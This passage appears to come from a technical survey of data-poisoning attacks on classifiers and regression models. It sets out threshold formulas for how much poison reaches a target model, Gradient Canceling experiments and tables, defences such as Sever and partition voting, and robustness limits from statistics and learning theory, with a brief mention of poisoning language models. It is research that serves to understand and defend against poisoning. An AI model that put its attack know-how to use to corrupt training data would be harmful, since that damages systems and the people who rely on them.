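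For poisoning, the promise that any dose will do depends on very large inputs. Lu and colleagues' construction for a small ratio ε puts the poison at a distance that grows roughly as 1/ε. In the last row of the table, the clean gradient lies entirely along the constant input, so the attacker would have to make that constant enormous. An attacker who can add only ordinary points has to use points labelled minus, and needs a ratio of about 0.14, not zero. (Lu and colleagues don't discuss this restriction, but it follows from the gradients above.)

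A cap on input size limits the benefit of shrinking the weights in general. The smaller the weights, the larger an input must be to reach a margin of 1.28. Once the cap rules out such inputs, G and |a| shrink at about the same rate and their ratio levels off. For a model without an offset, τ can't fall below d/R, where R is the maximum input length and d is the average signed distance of the clean examples from the target's boundary, positive for misclassified examples and negative for correctly classified ones. If d is 1 unit and R is 20 units, the target needs a poisoning ratio of at least 5%, however its weights are scaled.

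### What restrictions on the poison do to a classifier's threshold

No restriction on the data can reduce the amount of poison an attacker needs, so G/|a| remains a lower bound. It may no longer be exact, for two reasons.

The best margin may be unavailable. If no admissible example can have a margin above 0.5, the most one example can contribute is −0.189, and the bound rises from 3.6G to 5.3G. A lower limit on margins also creates a threshold for targets with a negative G, which did not have one before. If margins can't go below −10, one example contributes at most about 10, so a target with G = −0.5 needs a ratio of at least 5%.

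The other reason is that the attacker may be able to reach a margin of 1.28, but not with inputs whose direction also cancels the remaining coordinates. Pixel limits can easily cause this, since the line along g(clean) may leave the permitted range before the margin is large enough. No value of a accounts for this, and the attacker's true minimum could be well above the formula's result.

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, reach a related conclusion about accuracy without fixing a target. Their bound on the damage depends on how far the set of permitted points extends along the model's weights (the range that also determines a), how well separated the classes are, and how much each class varies along the same direction. With 3% poison, the best of the attacks they tried raised a linear classifier's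 error by less than 4 percentage points on two pairs of handwritten digits, but by more than 30 points on a collection of emails. They attribute most of the difference to these properties of the data. They also suggest that filtering out extreme points helps by shrinking the permitted set, though their experiments on that are preliminary.

### Regression with and without limits on the labels

In least-squares regression the loss is ½(s − y)², where s is the score and y is the label, and an example contributes s(s − y). If labels can be arbitrarily large, this contribution has no lower limit. An example with a score of 1 and a label of 1,001 contributes −1,000, and a larger label would make the contribution more negative. So a is minus infinity, τ is zero and any dose is enough for any target. Capping the inputs doesn't change this, because the attacker can still make the label as extreme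 as necessary.

Lu and colleagues extend the result to other convex losses of the error s − y that grow without limit, such as absolute error, if inputs and labels are both unbounded. Statisticians had already shown that these losses have a breakdown point of zero.

Real labels often have a range, such as ratings from one to five stars. Lu and colleagues do not work out this case, so the following derivation is an application of their formula, not a result from their paper. Suppose every label must lie between −B and B. For a given score s, the lowest contribution comes from the most extreme label with the same sign as s, and equals s² − B|s|. This is lowest when |s| is B/2, where it is −B²/4. So a = −B²/4, and for a positive G

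τ = 4G/B².

For example, a model with a slope but no offset is trained on two clean points, one at x = 1 with label 0.5 and one at x = −1 with label −0.5. The clean slope is 0.5, and the attacker wants −0.5. At the target, both clean points have a gradient of −1, and G is 0.5. If labels must lie between −1 and 1, τ is 2, so the attacker needs two poisoned points for every clean one. The best place for them is x = −1 with a label of 1, where the target's prediction is half the label. A point farther out has less effect because the target's prediction there is closer to the largest permitted label, or beyond it. If labels may go up to 10, τ falls to 0.02.

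Regression and classification therefore differ mostly in whether their labels are limited. A class label can't be extreme, so each poisoned example can offset only a limited amount of G. Regression also has a positive threshold when its labels must stay within a fixed range, although the threshold may be very low if that range is much wider than the range of the clean values.

### More than two classes

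A model with c classes calculates one score per class and converts the scores to probabilities. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, an example contributes the probability-weighted average of its scores minus the score of the correct class. If the scores are 2, 0 and 0 and the first class is correct, the probabilities are about 79%, 11% and 11%, the weighted average is 1.57, and the contribution is −0.43.

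The contribution is lowest when the correct class leads all the others by the same amount. The calculation then follows the two-class case, with c − 1 wrong classes in place of one, and the lowest value is −W((c − 1)/e). This gives the condition

ε ≥ G/W((c − 1)/e),

where G is now the inner product of the whole table of weights with its average clean gradient.

| Classes | W((c − 1)/e) | Lower bound on ε | Probability of the correct class at the best poison |
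|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 3.6G | 78% |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.91G | 48% |
| 200 | 3.15 | 0.32G | 24% |

Many wrong classes can together hold much of the probability even when the correct class has a large lead. One poisoned example can therefore contribute more, which lowers the bound.

This bound is necessary but, in general, not sufficient. For a linear model with several classes, Lu and colleagues' full condition requires the poison to cancel every entry in a square table of numbers with a row and a column for each class. The simple bound uses only the sum of the diagonal. That sum can be zero when the entries are not, for example when two of them are 3 and −3, so an attacker could meet the bound and still have no poison that works. Lu and colleagues note that weighting the entries differently gives other necessary conditions, some possibly stricter, but they don't pursue this.

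The reported value is usually the two-class value of 3.6G, even for problems with ten or more classes. It is not a proven limit for those problems, so a successful attack somewhat below it would not contradict the theory.

*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* applies the multi-class bound to ten and 200 classes but prints the constant as W(c − 1/e), which looks like a misplaced bracket. For ten classes, the printed formula gives 1.72 instead of 1.10, which would make the thresholds about a third too low. If the calculations contain the same error, it would not affect the paper's comparisons within a dataset, because it would change every threshold there by the same factor.

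### Neural networks

Most neural-network classifiers end in a linear layer. The earlier layers, with parameters u, turn an input into a list of numbers called features, and the last layer, with weights W, turns the features into class scores. At a stationary point the gradients for u and W are both zero. Lu and colleagues keep only the condition on W. This condition has the same form as the one for a linear model with the features as its inputs, so the multi-class bound applies to the last layer.

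The gradient for the whole network can be zero only if the gradient for its last layer is zero, so the condition is necessary. If the poisoning ratio is below the bound, no poison can make those weights stationary, whatever the earlier layers compute.

It isn't sufficient, partly because the same poisoned examples also have to cancel the gradients of the earlier layers, which usually hold most of the parameters. Even in the last layer, cancellation may fail because an attacker chooses images or text rather than features, and the network may not produce the features needed. Suppose a two-class network's features all lie between −1 and 1 and the absolute values of its last-layer weights add up to 0.5. No input can have a margin above 0.5, so the bound is 5.3G, as in the restricted linear case.

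Freezing the earlier layers removes the condition on u, and Lu and colleagues note that their linear results carry over to any fixed set of features. But the threshold stays exact only if the attacker can produce any features, which is a strong assumption when those features must come from passing a real image through a trained network.

The last layer also sets a minimum number of distinct poisoned examples. Each example's last-layer gradient is a table formed by multiplying each of its features by its error on each class. This table has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. If the clean gradient has rank r, the poison therefore needs at least r distinct examples to cancel it. By contrast, Koh and colleagues showed that two distinct points are enough for two-class linear models.

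Meeting a necessary condition can be far from sufficient, as the targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 photographs in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* show. In the paper's main comparison, the bounds averaged under 0.4% for every combination of classes, and the attacks used a 1% dose. Yet attempts to get aeroplanes classified as the most resistant of the other classes succeeded only 57% of the time. The changes to each image also had to be imperceptible, a restriction the formula doesn't include, and each bound covered only one set of target weights.

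## What experiments show above and below the threshold

If the theory is right, no poison below τ can cancel the gradient at the target parameters, while suitable poison above τ often can. Lu and colleagues tested this on problems ranging from 200 points in a plane to 100,000 small photographs. The gradient behaved much as the theory predicts, but accuracy followed the threshold less closely. In several models, most of the drop in accuracy occurred at poison levels below a tenth of τ.

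### How the test works

Lu and colleagues start with a model trained on clean data and overwrite its weights, within a limit on the size of the change, to get a target with low accuracy. A looser limit gives a more harmful target but also a higher τ. They then search for poison with a method they call Gradient Canceling, which minimises

½ ‖g(clean) + ε g(poison)‖²,

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. This quantity is zero exactly when the poison cancels the clean gradient at the target. The search changes only the inputs of the poisoned examples and leaves their labels alone.

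Finally, they train a new model from scratch to convergence on the clean and poisoned data together, and measure its accuracy on clean test data. The gradient left over after the search indicates whether the target is reachable. The accuracy after retraining indicates how much harm the poison does, which can be large even if the model never reaches the target.

### Small problems with a sharp threshold

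The smallest test has four clusters of 50 points, labelled by the logical rule OR. Logistic regression trained on the clean points classifies all of them correctly. Lu and colleagues targeted a grid of weights that misclassify every point, and calculated the threshold τ for each. Poisoning reduced accuracy to 0% only when the poisoning ratio was at least τ. The leftover gradient shrank as the ratio grew, with a clear change at τ.

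This threshold applies to particular weights, not to zero accuracy in general. Shrinking the weights would lower τ without correcting any errors, so an attacker who could place poison arbitrarily far away would need very little of it to produce some model with zero accuracy.

Lu and colleagues got similar results with 1,000 artificial examples with ten features each, and with MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7. Once the ratio passed τ, the poisoned models lost about as much accuracy as the targets. In higher dimensions, the search tended to need a ratio above τ, the theoretical minimum. They attribute this largely to the search becoming harder to complete.

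### Larger image classifiers

The next table covers full MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 are standard convolutional networks with 18 and 34 layers. The last five columns show how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost. *Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild* (Lu, 2025) gives the same results in full.

| Model and data | Clean accuracy | τ | Target itself | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = τ |
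|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35% | 1.15 | 70.87 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 | 69.66 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 98.04% | 2.48 | 20.03 | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 | 19.05 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13% | 0.98 | 24.78 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 | 23.77 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 1.29 | 21.69 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 | 19.98 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.65% | 1.08 | 24.77 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 | 22.79 |

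At a ratio of τ, every model did at least 92% of the damage its target does. That agrees with the theory, but the agreement may partly reflect how Lu and colleagues choose targets. They describe a procedure that keeps only targets for which the search, at a ratio near τ, cuts its objective to less than a tenth of the starting value, and then picks the most harmful of those. If they chose the targets in the table this way, they had already dropped the ones that the search could not get close to at τ. The criterion is also fairly loose, because the objective is a squared length and the leftover gradient can still be almost a third as long as it was at the start.

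Poisoning below τ can still do much of the damage, so τ is not a safe limit. Logistic regression has a τ of 1.15, but at a ratio of 0.1 it had already lost 63.83 points, or 90% of what the target loses. ResNet-18 has a τ of 1.29, but at a ratio of 0.03, about a fortieth of τ, it lost 13.73 points, or 63% of the target's loss.

This doesn't contradict the theory, because the retrained models never had to reach their targets. An amount of poison too small to hold a model at its target can still move it most of the way there. In the averaging example, reaching w = 4 takes a contamination fraction of exactly 25%, but half that fraction already moves w from 2 to 3.

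Most of the models also lost accuracy fastest as the first poisoned images were added. ResNet-18's accuracy fell 13.73 points with three poisoned images for every 100 clean ones, and only another 4.60 points when the three were increased to 100. No model's accuracy held steady until the poisoning reached τ and then dropped sharply.

Accuracy may fall faster near the threshold, but the evidence is weak. In all four models with a τ above 1, accuracy fell more per added image between a ratio of 1 and τ than between 0.1 and 1. ResNet-34, for example, lost 4.04 points as the ratio rose from 0.1 to 1, then another 2.64 as it rose by 0.08 to reach τ. But Lu and colleagues give one figure for each dose, with no error range, and two separate searches could easily differ by a couple of points. The fully connected network lost 7 points between a ratio of 1 and its τ of 2.48, but there are no measurements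 in between to show whether the loss was gradual.

In the same runs, two older methods lowered logistic regression's accuracy by only 4.01 and 8.14 points at a ratio of 0.1, while Gradient Canceling lowered it by 63.83. In some cases, the choice of method mattered less at higher ratios. At a ratio of 1, the better of the older methods lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 17.21 points, about one point less than Gradient Canceling did.

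Lu and colleagues also tried replacing clean images with poisoned ones instead of adding to them. At a dose of 3% on MNIST, this increased the damage by at most 0.25 points. However, they removed clean images at random, and an attacker who removed the most useful ones might do more damage.

### Which threshold the table uses

The values of τ in the table come from the two-class formula, which is not a proven bound for ten or 200 classes. The proven bounds are roughly 0.29, 0.63, 0.25, 0.33 and 0.10, in the order of the table.

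The damage below the threshold doesn't depend on this choice. A ratio of 0.03 is below the proven bound for all five models, and a ratio of 0.1 is below it for all except ResNet-34, whose bound is very close to 0.1.

The choice does affect how to read another set of tests. Lu and colleagues checked whether poison below τ could cancel the gradient. On MNIST, they held the ratio at 1 and tried targets with different thresholds, then held the target fixed and varied the ratio. Whenever the ratio was below τ, the leftover gradient stopped shrinking before reaching zero, at a level that depended on how far below τ the ratio was. They take this to confirm the theory.

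The evidence is weaker for some ten-class targets. If a target's two-class τ is between 1 and about 4, its proven bound is below 1, so the theory doesn't rule out reaching the target at a ratio of 1. The search may have failed for these targets because no suitable poison exists, or because it got stuck.

One of Lu and colleagues' own experiments suggests that the search can miss poison that exists. They took as a target a logistic-regression model from an earlier attack on MNIST, which had used a poisoning ratio of 1 and lowered accuracy by 8.97 points. They used the two-class formula to calculate a τ of 2.33 for this model, but the earlier attack had produced it with less than half that much poison. Unless the original training stopped well short of a zero gradient, 2.33 can't be a true minimum. (The proven ten-class bound, about 0.59, is consistent with the earlier attack.) At a ratio of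 1, Gradient Canceling reproduced only 5.53 of the 8.97 points. Lu and colleagues don't remark on the discrepancy, but it is a good reason to treat the tabulated thresholds as estimates.

### Halved targets

Halving the target's weights lowered τ for all three MNIST models, including a drop from 2.48 to 1.41 for the fully connected network. Lu and colleagues ran the attack on each model at ratios of 0.03, 0.1 and 1, and the halved target did more damage than the original in all nine cases. The increase was largest for logistic regression at 0.03, where the loss nearly doubled, and was under one point for the convolutional network at a ratio of 1.

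One of these runs also shows why accuracy is a poor test of whether training has reached a target. At a ratio of 1, well above the halved target's τ of 0.54, logistic regression lost 79.55 points of accuracy, while the target loses only 70.87. Logistic regression has a convex loss, so if the poison had fully cancelled the gradient, retraining should have produced a model as accurate as the target. The retrained model was less accurate, so either the search or the retraining stopped before the gradient reached zero. An attacker who wants low accuracy would still have succeeded.

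### Poison that has to look like data

The attacks in the main results had no limit on pixel values, so the poisoned images could contain values that no real image has. When Lu and colleagues clipped the poison to the range of the clean images, the damage to logistic regression at a ratio of 0.1 fell from 63.83 points to 26.77. Ten times as much clipped poison raised the damage only to 28.99 points, far short of the target's 70.87, so adding more poison seems to strengthen the clipped attack very little.

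Requiring the poison to resemble real images weakens the attack further. In the frozen-layer experiments of *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, unrestricted poison at a ratio of 0.03 lowered accuracy by 29.54 points when the last layer was trained on the same dataset as the frozen layers, and by 39.35 points when it was trained on a new one. With a penalty on differences from real images, the drops were 2.50 and 4.40 points.

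The target-free attack by Engstrom and colleagues did far more damage than Gradient Canceling, though it was also restricted to valid images. It left a CIFAR-10 network less accurate than a single-layer network trained on clean data, which they report reaches 83%. At least in that setting, Gradient Canceling's small losses were due to the method, not the requirement that images be valid.

### Defences

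Lu and colleagues tried several defences against their attack. The one that worked best across the whole training set was Sever, which looks for examples with unusual gradients and removes the most extreme ones. The number it removes depends on the poisoning ratio, so the test assumes that the defender knows the dose. The table shows the accuracy lost on MNIST, in percentage points. (For logistic regression at 0.03, this comparison has 22.79 where the main results have 22.97.)

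| Model | ε | Unrestricted poison | Unrestricted, with Sever | Clipped poison | Clipped, with Sever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.03 | 22.79 | 12.81 | 11.28 | 9.66 |
| Logistic regression | 0.1 | 63.83 | 59.79 | 26.77 | 25.53 |
| Logistic regression | 1 | 67.01 | 65.01 | 28.99 | 27.89 |
| Convolutional network | 0.03 | 9.55 | 5.55 | 5.87 | 4.36 |
| Convolutional network | 0.1 | 20.10 | 16.55 | 12.50 | 11.32 |
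| Convolutional network | 1 | 23.80 | 21.05 | 13.32 | 12.51 |

The defence Sever undid more than 40% of the damage from unrestricted poison at a ratio of 0.03, but only 6% of the damage to logistic regression at 0.1. It was less effective against clipped poison, presumably because clipped images stand out less. A developer can also clip every input to the valid range. At a ratio of 0.1, clipping alone would have saved logistic regression 37 points, compared with 4 for Sever. Two other defences, one that removes examples with a large estimated influence and one that trains on randomly altered copies of the data, always recovered less than one point.

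Deep Partition Aggregation splits the training set into many parts, trains a separate model on each and takes a vote, so one poisoned example can affect only one vote. Lu and colleagues tested it at a ratio of 0.008. With 1,200 parts, it reduced the loss from 8.25 points to 4.68 for logistic regression and from 2.77 to 1.66 for the convolutional network.

However, each part is small, and models trained on less data are less accurate. Splitting the data lowered the convolutional network's accuracy from 99.13% to 95.53% before any poisoning. Subtracting each loss from the model's own clean accuracy puts the poisoned network at about 93.9% with the defence and 96.4% without it, so the defence lowered accuracy more than the attack did. The defence was worthwhile for logistic regression, which ended up at about 86.7% with it and 84.1% without it. The accuracy figures leave out the defence's guarantee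 that, for about 47% of the test images, no attack of the certified size could have changed the network's prediction.

A developer who discovers poisoned data only after training can try to remove its influence with approximate unlearning, which avoids retraining the model from scratch. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested practical methods of this kind and found that they don't remove the effects of poisoning, including those of indiscriminate attacks.

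### What the attacker knows

Gradient Canceling relies on inside knowledge of the model and its clean data. If a fully informed attacker can't reach a target with a given amount of poisoned data, a less informed one can't either, so the lower bound holds for all attackers. But the damage reported in the tables is what a well-informed attacker can do, and others may achieve much less.

Poisoned data can still do some damage when the model the attacker designed it for differs from the one trained on it. For example, the poison that Engstrom and colleagues designed for a modified network kept most of its effect on a conventional one.

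### Poison that changes during training

All the attacks described so far fix the poison before training begins. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025) study a much more powerful attacker, who sees the model's current weights at every step and adds newly made images to each batch, the small group of examples the model trains on in that step. The attacker can't see the clean images in the batch but has a similar set to work from.

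Bouaziz and colleagues began with attacks from distributed learning, where many computers train one model together and a malicious participant can send any gradient it likes. These attacks reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 10%, the level of random guessing, with a contamination fraction of 1%. They then tested whether images could do the same. At each step, they computed a harmful gradient and searched for valid images whose own gradient came close to it. Such images might not exist, because an image has only 3,072 pixel values to adjust and a network has far more parameters.

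With plain gradient descent, poisoned images at a contamination fraction of 1% reduced the network to random guessing. Training diverged in three of the four runs. An attacker who only wants to wreck the model can get around the reachability threshold this way, because the threshold applies to a fixed set of poison and to parameters where training could converge.

The result depended heavily on the training method. Adam, a widely used method that rescales each step, prevented the collapse. Even at 20% contamination, the network's best validation accuracy fell only from 67.1% to between 61% and 63%, although reaching it took 17 to 34 passes through the data instead of four. Bouaziz and colleagues also tested a filter that discards gradients far from the others. They set it to tolerate 10% contamination, but one form of the attack got past it at 5% and drastically reduced accuracy. The attack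 was weaker when the poison had to stay close to real images, and keeping an earlier version of the model limited the harm.

The 1% figure is also hard to compare with the doses in the other experiments, because this attacker makes new poisoned images on every pass through the data, while an ordinary attacker's images repeat. Over the planned 50 passes, poisoning 1% of every batch would produce about half as many different poisoned images as there are clean ones. Bouaziz and colleagues describe their set-up as a worst case and call it impractical for now.

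## Breakdown points and the contamination a learner can withstand

The reachability threshold τ is defined for one set of target parameters. Statisticians have long used a cruder measure, the breakdown point, which is the smallest fraction of contaminated data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from its clean value. Both numbers describe a particular training method. Learning theorists have also calculated the most poisoned data that any method could withstand.

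### The mean and the median

In the 1960s Peter Huber studied data in which a fraction λ comes from an arbitrary source and the rest from the distribution the statistician assumed. Hampel (1971), in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness*, defined the breakdown point in terms of such mixed distributions. David Donoho and Huber later introduced a version for finite data sets, which counts how many data points an attacker has to corrupt to make an estimator break down. Davies and Gather, in *The Breakdown Point*, describe this version as simple and intuitive.

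The values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have a mean and median of 3. Replacing the 5 with 1,000 raises the mean to 202, and a larger number would raise it further, without limit. One bad value is enough to do this however many good ones there are, so the mean's breakdown point is effectively zero. The same replacement leaves the median at 3. Replacing two values can raise the median to 5 at most, because three original values remain and the middle value of the five can't be above all of them. An attacker who replaces three values can put the median anywhere. That is 60% of this data set, and the share needed falls towards one half as the data set grows. An attacker who adds values instead needs five, which is a poisoning ratio of 1 and a contamination fraction of 50%.

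Loh (2023) notes in *Robust statistics* that no estimator has a higher breakdown point than the median among those whose result shifts by the same amount as the data. To see why, suppose half the values are genuine and the other half are copies of them with a million added. Nothing in the data shows which half is genuine, and an estimate close to one half is about a million away from the other.

The mean is fragile because a value pulls on it harder the farther away it is, whereas every value pulls on the median equally hard. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, proved that a family of estimators between these two shares the median's breakdown point of one half, as long as the pull is bounded and never decreases with distance.

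This protection is harder to get when each data point has many coordinates. Donoho and Gasko (1992), in *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness*, studied estimators that don't depend on the choice of coordinate system. Several of these discard apparent outliers and average the rest. Their breakdown points are at most 1/(d + 1) in d dimensions, or 1% when d is 99. A generalised median can reach a breakdown point of one third if the data are symmetric.

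An estimator with a high breakdown point can still offer poor protection. In the example, 40% contamination doesn't break the median but can move it to the edge of the genuine data. Loh calls the breakdown point "a very rough notion" that doesn't account for how the data are distributed.

### What reachability adds

Least-squares regression breaks down as easily as the mean. Fitting a line through the origin to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) gives a slope of 1. Adding one point at x = 1 with label y changes the slope to (14 + y)/15, so an attacker who chooses y can make the slope as large as they like.

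The same formula shows that the attacker can also choose the slope. For example, a label of −29 makes it exactly −1. This is a simple case of the earlier result that, with unrestricted data, any dose can reach any regression target. Lu and colleagues note that copies of a single well-placed point are enough. The breakdown point shows that the parameters can grow without limit, but it doesn't show that an attacker can choose their values.

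Reachability is also useful when the breakdown point is uninformative. If every value must lie between 0 and 10, the average must too, so it never formally breaks down. But in the earlier averaging example, which had a cap of 10, a contamination fraction of 25% was enough to double the average.

### What no learner can guarantee

A better training method might withstand more poison, but only up to a limit that Kearns and Li proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. The limit applies to every method, regardless of its computing power or how much data it has. In their setting, an attacker controls a fraction λ of the examples, and the learner must keep its error on clean data below e for any true rule and any distribution of inputs.

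Their proof constructs two possible rules that produce identical data. It uses four inputs because their learner draws positive and negative examples separately, but the same argument works with two. Suppose 900 of 1,000 clean examples show a common input, whose label is always minus. The other 100 show a rare input, whose label is plus under one rule and minus under the other. A learner that gets the rare input wrong has an error of 10%.

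The attacker adds 100 copies of the rare input with the wrong label. Whichever rule is true, the learner now sees the common input 900 times and the rare input 200 times, 100 labelled plus and 100 labelled minus, so it can only guess which rule is true.

In general, the rare input makes up a share e of the clean data. Its true labels are then a fraction (1 − λ)e of the whole training set, and its false labels a fraction λ. The two truths look the same when these are equal, which happens at

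λ = e / (1 + e).

For e = 0.1, the threshold is 9.1%. The threshold is simpler as a poisoning ratio, where ε equals e. No learner can guarantee an error below 10% once there is one poisoned example for every ten clean ones. The limit still applies if the attacker can add more examples than this, because the extra ones can be clean. Collecting more data at the same λ doesn't help, because the clean and poisoned counts grow in proportion.

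Random mistakes do much less harm than malicious ones. If 9.1% of all labels were flipped at random, only about nine of the rare input's 100 labels would be wrong, so the majority would still be right. Many kinds of rule can be learned despite random flips at any rate below one half. A malicious attacker does more harm by putting all the poison where clean data are scarcest.

Kearns and Li also showed that the limit is within a constant factor of what a learner can tolerate when the set of candidate rules is finite. In that case, a learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements with a large enough sample succeeds whenever λ is below e/4. With e = 0.1, the highest tolerable contamination fraction therefore lies between 2.5% and 9.1%. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that if λ is below the upper limit by a margin Δ, the learner needs at least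 on the order of e/Δ² examples, so shrinking the margin to a tenth of its size raises this requirement a hundredfold.

Learners that see only positive examples can withstand far less contamination. For rules of the form "all of these conditions hold" over n yes-or-no attributes, Kearns and Li's limit is below e/(n − 1), where e is the permitted error. With 101 attributes and a permitted error of 10%, the limit is below 0.1%.

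Checking every candidate rule usually takes far too long, and practical learners may tolerate less contamination. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, compared an attacker who corrupts a randomly selected part of the data with a stronger one who chooses which examples to corrupt. With unlimited computing time, a learner can keep its error to the order of λ against either attacker. The two attackers are also nearly equivalent for fast learners that have to work for every mix of inputs. If one such learner can cope with the weaker attacker, another can cope with the stronger one at the same dose.

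But when the distribution of inputs is fixed in advance, the gap between the rates of random and attacker-placed corruption that fast learners can withstand can be arbitrarily large, assuming standard cryptography is sound. For some tasks, a fast learner does well at a given rate of random corruption, but an attacker can keep every fast learner below 51% accuracy with a hundredth of that rate. The gap shrinks to a factor of two for learners that ignore contradictory pairs, in which the same input appears with both labels.

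These are all limits on what can be guaranteed. Kearns and Li's example relies on an input whose label cannot be inferred from the rest of the data. But photographs of a rare breed of dog usually resemble those of other dogs, so 9.1% poison need not lower a real classifier's accuracy by ten points.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

In the two-input example, the attacker needed one poisoned example for each clean example of the rare input, and the 900 others didn't matter. This suggests that the number of poisoned examples needed to corrupt a prediction depends on how much of the clean data is relevant to it. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) generalised this idea in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*. They conjectured that if even the best learner needs at least n clean examples to reliably get a given input right, then no defence can tolerate more than on the order of N/n poisoned examples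 in a training set of N.

For example, if n is 500 and N is 50,000, the lethal dose is on the order of 100 examples, or 0.2% of the data. This estimate leaves out an unknown constant factor, so the true figure might be 30 or 300. The tolerable number grows in proportion to the data set, whereas in some language-model experiments a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents was enough regardless of the data set's size. The estimate assumes a strong attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data and can remove examples as well as add them.

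Wang and colleagues analyse three cases. In the simplest, inputs fall into k obvious groups and the learner only has to learn each group's label. With 100 equally common groups, it needs on the order of 100 examples before it is likely to have seen one from any given group. An attacker can swap the labels of two groups by changing 2% of the data, and the result looks exactly like clean data in which those two groups really do have the swapped labels. In the second case, each input has its own unrelated label, so the learner has to memorise them all, and the same counting applies to single inputs instead of groups.

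The third case has k classes whose examples form bell-shaped clusters. Δ, a number between 0 and 1, gets smaller as the input's distances from the two nearest cluster centres become more equal. Wang and colleagues prove that the learner needs at least on the order of k/Δ clean examples, and that poisoning a share of about Δ/k of the data defeats any defence. These results match the conjecture only if k/Δ examples are also enough, which the proof doesn't establish.

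That gap matters when labels are noisy. Suppose people label an input plus 55% of the time, so that plus is the right prediction. About 160 clean labels are enough to identify the majority with 90% confidence. With 100,000 labels, N/n is therefore about 600, but plus leads by about 10,000 votes, and a simple majority vote survives until the attacker has added nearly that many. If the majority is 51%, N/n drops to about 24 while the lead is still 2,000. No single constant fits both, so the conjecture can't be right as a general statement about noisy labels. (This isn't one of Wang and colleagues' cases, but it follows from counting votes.)

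The 1/n rule has better support as a statement about worst-case guarantees. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who sees the test example before changing a fraction λ of the training data. The results depend on the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that a class of models can label in every possible combination. Earlier work had shown that if some model in the class is perfect, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is on the order of dλ. Chornomaz and colleagues proved that if no model is perfect, the learner's unavoidable error beyond that of the best model is about √(dλ). With d = 10 and λ = 0.1%, these come to roughly 1% and 10%, ignoring constants. In both settings, the share of poison a learner can tolerate is about one over the number of clean examples needed for the same error.

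To do this well with imperfect models, the learner has to randomise its predictions. A learner with a fixed rule changes its answer at some exact count of labels. If the labels for an input are almost evenly split, an attacker who knows the test label can make the answer wrong by shifting that count slightly. A randomised learner's chance of giving each answer can change gradually with the count.

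Deep Partition Aggregation, the voting defence described earlier, could split 50,000 examples into 100 parts of 500. If 80 of the 100 models vote for the right answer and 20 for a wrong one, an attacker has to change 30 votes to force a tie, which takes at least 30 added or removed examples. The defence therefore tolerates on the order of N/n poisoned examples, which is the most possible if the conjecture is true. A learner that needs less data allows more parts. Wang and colleagues tried this by training on automatically altered copies of the images, and doubled the number of poisoned examples the defence could provably withstand on CIFAR-10, at similar accuracy. The number more than tripled on a set of traffic-sign photographs.

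### Why some data sets resist poisoning

Suya and colleagues argue in their 2023 work on linear classifiers that the conjecture can greatly overstate the threat from indiscriminate attacks. Under the conjecture, the attacker can remove clean examples, which many real attackers can't do. The attacker can also use the whole budget on a single test input, but someone trying to lower overall accuracy has to use one set of poison against all the inputs.

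On MNIST, a voting defence with 1,200 parts can't guarantee any prediction once 600 of the 60,000 training images may be poisoned, because 600 images could corrupt half the votes. Yet when Lu and colleagues attacked an undefended network with three times as many poisoned images, it was still about 90% accurate. A better attack might do more damage, but Suya and colleagues doubt that any could reduce the accuracy to zero with so little poisoned data.

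For linear classifiers, they derive an upper limit on the damage. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so the poisoned model can't have a higher loss on the poisoned data than the clean model would. Suppose the clean model has an average hinge loss of 0.05 on clean data, and no permitted example can give it a loss above 5. At a poisoning ratio of 3%, the poisoned model's loss is then at most 0.05 + 0.03 × 5 = 0.20. Every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the poisoned model misclassifies at most 20% of clean examples, whatever the attack.

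The table shows the damage that the worst of four attacks did to support vector machines at 3% poison. It also lists the ratios of the separation between classes to their spread and to the permitted range of the poison, all measured along the direction that the clean classifier uses to separate the classes. Higher ratios should mean more resistance.

| Data | Clean error | Added error, in points | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ permitted range |
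|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Census incomes | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogs and fish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Emails (spam filter) | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

A model's error on clean data does not reliably predict how vulnerable it is to poisoning. The census classifier is wrong about a fifth of the time on clean data, but poisoning makes it only slightly worse. The spam filter is accurate on clean data, but its accuracy collapses when it is poisoned.

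One of their experiments isolates the effect of the permitted pixel range. When they let poisoned pixels reach three times the normal maximum on the digits 1 and 7, the added error doubled from 2.2 to 4.4 points. The clean images stayed the same, and so did n, so the Lethal Dose Conjecture can't account for the change.

The evidence for the other properties is mostly correlational and comes from a handful of data sets. The measures also did not explain the results for neural networks with different architectures. A small network on MNIST scored as more vulnerable than ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 but lost less accuracy.

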